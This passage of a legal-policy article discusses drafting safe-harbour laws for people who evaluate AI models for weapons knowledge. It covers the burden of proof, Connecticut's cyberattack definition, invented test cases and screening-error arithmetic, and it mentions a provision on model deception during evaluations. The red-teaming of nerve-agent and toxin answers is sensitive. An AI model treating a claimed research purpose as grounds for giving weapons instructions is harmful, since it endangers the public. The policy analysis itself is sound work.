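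> *In a criminal case, once a defendant produces some evidence that she met these conditions, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that she did not. In a civil case, she must show that she probably met them.*

If the clause made the defendant "prove" that she met the conditions, a jury that found the evidence evenly balanced would have to convict her. The drafter could instead make the lack of protection part of the offence. A court might then follow *Ruan* and require the government to prove that the defendant knew she was outside the clause. That would protect people who were honest but careless, and a legislature may not want to protect them when the carelessness concerns a nerve agent.

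> *No state may punish a protected act. Nobody may recover damages merely because terms of service forbade an evaluation. This section does not bar claims for injury caused by carelessness, and does not narrow any other exception or defence.*

Without the first sentence, a state prosecutor could charge the same conduct under state law. The rule on damages does not stop a developer from closing an account. A stronger version could require an independent appeal and reinstatement, which Longpre and colleagues ask companies to promise voluntarily. Forbidding suspensions altogether would be unwise, because a company that sees repeated weapons questions cannot tell at first who is asking.

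The final sentence keeps the new exemption from implying that older ones, such as the research wording in § 175, no longer apply. No American clause can change foreign law, so the non-profit's British colleague would still need a reasonable excuse under section 58.

### Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) protects authorised testers by defining the harm to exclude their work. Under the rules for AI developers that took effect on 1 October 2026, a "cyberattack" means entering a computer or network without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given, and impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. A tester who stays within the owner's permission does not carry out a cyberattack, even if she crashes the server. The definition also excludes an intruder who only copies files, because copying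 impairs neither integrity nor availability.

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* compares this with two other wordings. A Michigan bill covers any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not mention authorisation. California's law covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. That excludes a test that a person directs, but it could cover an authorised test that an automated scanner runs overnight. Connecticut also uses the oversight wording, but its authorisation element excludes the overnight test.

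The definition excludes an authorised test from the risks that a developer must plan for, but the developer may still treat the test as misuse and block it. The article therefore also proposes a sentence stating that nothing in the act requires a developer to restrict, refuse or monitor good-faith security research on systems that the user has permission to test. The article acknowledges that the acts contain no such requirement anyway, but the sentence would give a company's lawyers something to cite when an auditor asks why the model answers these requests. Legislators could easily add a matching sentence for protected weapons evaluations.

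The authorisation element is harder to copy into a weapons offence because the method for making a nerve agent, unlike a computer, has no owner who can give permission. An offence of possessing weapons instructions "without authorisation" would have to name someone who could give it, which would create a licensing scheme. The nearest equivalent for weapons information is to make a harmful purpose part of the offence, as Congress did in § 175(a).

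Drafters could also adapt two smaller provisions of the Act. Its definition of "deployment" excludes giving a third party a model mainly to evaluate it. Its description of the risk of a model deceiving its developer excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit such use". In both, the Connecticut General Assembly distinguished a test from an event in the outside world, but neither provision protects the evaluator.

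### Six cases

These cases are invented. In each one, a person who loses the clause's protection can be convicted only if the government proves that they broke some other law.

Suppose a developer pays a two-person firm to ask an unreleased model 300 questions about toxins. The clause protects the firm, the developer and the cloud company that stores the files, and the fee does not change the firm's main purpose. The firm's confidentiality agreement still applies, because the clause overrides only terms of service that forbid evaluation. The firm needs the Office's approval to have a Brazilian toxicologist grade controlled answers, and the developer's contract cannot substitute for that approval.

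An unaffiliated researcher downloads an open-weight model and tests it at home. She has written down her question and keeps the model's answers on an encrypted drive that only she can open. She gets the same protection as the firm. She may have to report to the Office, because the model's developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The "accredited research institution" wording would have given her no protection, although she did the same things as the firm.

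If a researcher runs a careful test and then posts every transcript online, including working instructions, the clause does not protect the publication. Drafters can choose whether she also loses protection for the earlier work. Under the illustrative clause, she keeps it if her main purpose was honest and she stored the files properly until she posted them, because otherwise one bad decision would turn months of lawful work into a series of offences. Posting the instructions may break export law, though probably not § 842(p).

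Another researcher doubts that a model's answer is correct and orders ingredients to test it in a laboratory. The clause covers his transcripts, but the ordinary weapons statutes apply from the order onward. This boundary is deliberately abrupt, because a clause that covered "reasonable verification" would invite people to test instructions for nerve agents by making them.

Police arrest a man after a threat against his former employer and find 60 chats about poisons. He says that he was testing the model. He has no written research question, no grades for the model's answers and no report, and his last 20 messages ask about delivery to one building. The clause requires a written question, so he is not protected, and the jury does not have to decide what he was thinking. The same requirement excludes an honest amateur who forgot to write anything down. A drafter who finds that too harsh could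 treat a written question as evidence of purpose instead of requiring one, but some false claims of research would then get further in court.

In the last case, a thief uses a stolen password to copy an honest evaluator's files. She had restricted access, kept a log and set a deletion date, and she reported the theft to the Office the next day. She keeps her protection because it depends on her precautions, not on the outcome. If the clause had required the files to "remain secure", she would have lost her defence through somebody else's crime and had a strong reason to hide the theft. A person injured through the leak could still sue her for carelessness, and her records would be her best evidence that she took care. If she had stored the files in a folder that former staff could open, she would have lost protection for storing them.

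### An invented example of screening error

Suppose that 1,000 people ask the Office for approval. Five have a pretext and 995 are honest. The Office's screen stops four of the five, but it also rejects 10% of the honest applicants, or about 100 people. The Office therefore rejects about 104 people, only four of whom deserve it, and approves about 896, including one applicant with a pretext.

Whether this is a good screen depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let one unit be the harm from rejecting one honest evaluator, such as a flaw going unfound. The table shows the total harm from three rules if approving an impostor does 10, 100 or 2,000 units.

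| Harm from approving one impostor | Approve everyone | Use the screen | Approve nobody | Least harmful rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 110 | 995 | Approve everyone |
| 100 | 500 | 200 | 995 | Use the screen |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 2,100 | 995 | Approve nobody |

The screen prevents four wrong approvals but causes about 100 wrong rejections, so it is worth using if a wrong approval does more than about 25 times the harm of a wrong rejection. Approving nobody would also stop the one remaining impostor, but it would reject about 896 more honest people, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong approval does more than about 900 times the harm. A wrong approval for nuclear weapon design may well do that much harm, which would support leaving that work to government testers.

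The harm from a wrong approval is only the extra harm it adds, which is much less than the harm from an attack, because an impostor can already download an open-weight model. Suppose an attack would do a million units of harm. If approval raises its probability by one in 100,000, the expected harm from a wrong approval is 10 units and the Office should approve everyone. If the increase is one in 1,000, the expected harm is 1,000 units and the Office should approve nobody. Nobody can estimate that probability well enough to be confident which rule is right.

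Allowing appeals would help. If an independent reviewer reinstated half of the honest people the Office had rejected, and no impostors, the screen would become worthwhile at about 12 times instead of 25.

Handing the screening to outside bodies might not help. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits could decide who gets access to company models, much as the University of Michigan has been the intermediary for research on Meta's user data. Those bodies would be held responsible for any misuse by people they let in but not for turning honest people away, so they would probably reject more than 10% of honest applicants.

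With only an after-the-fact defence, nobody has to apply, so all 995 honest people and all five impostors can start. Suppose that police later investigate 20 of the 1,000, including four impostors, and that the courts make mistakes at the same rate as the screen. The courts would catch about three of the four impostors and wrongly disbelieve one or two of the 16 honest people. That is far fewer than the 100 honest people the screen refused, but those one or two might go to prison. The criminal standard of proof should make such mistakes rarer than 10%. However, if 100 honest people are too afraid to test at all, as much research is lost as under the screen.

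The illustrative clause uses both methods. A wrongly rejected evaluator can still test and claim the defence for everything except controlled releases to foreign nationals, so each mistaken rejection does less harm and the Office can be stricter. Rejected impostors can also continue, so the screen is less useful against them, though one who is later arrested would be claiming a purpose that the Office had already doubted.

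### Common drafting failures

- Protecting the evaluator but not the developer or cloud host. The host has the files on its machines, and once its own filters flag them it may know what they are. If the law leaves it exposed, its lawyers will tell it to close the account. A purpose test that applied to everyone would have the same effect, because a host's main purpose is to sell storage. The illustrative clause therefore asks only about the evaluator's purpose.
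- Protecting the test but not the repair. The illustrative clause has this fault, since its list of acts does not include using the answers to improve a safeguard. Congress would need to add that.
- Borrowing a definition of "frontier" models from a law about developers' duties. Connecticut's duties apply to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. An exemption with that threshold would leave out small specialised models, including the kind of drug-discovery model that designed nerve agents in 2022.
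- Requiring a flaw. If protection depends on reporting a problem, an evaluator whose test shows that the model is safe has nothing to report and no protection. The reporting duty should apply only when there is hazardous output.
- Ignoring automation. An evaluator may have one model put thousands of questions to another, and may never read most of the answers. The statute should say that she "asks" through software that she runs, and that this does not cover the software breaking into someone else's computer.
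- Forgetting files that already exist. An evaluator who finished a test last year cannot write down her question before it began. The non-profit would be in this position with its 40 transcripts. A short grace period could let such groups lock the files, tell the Office about them, and either delete them or move them to an approved store.
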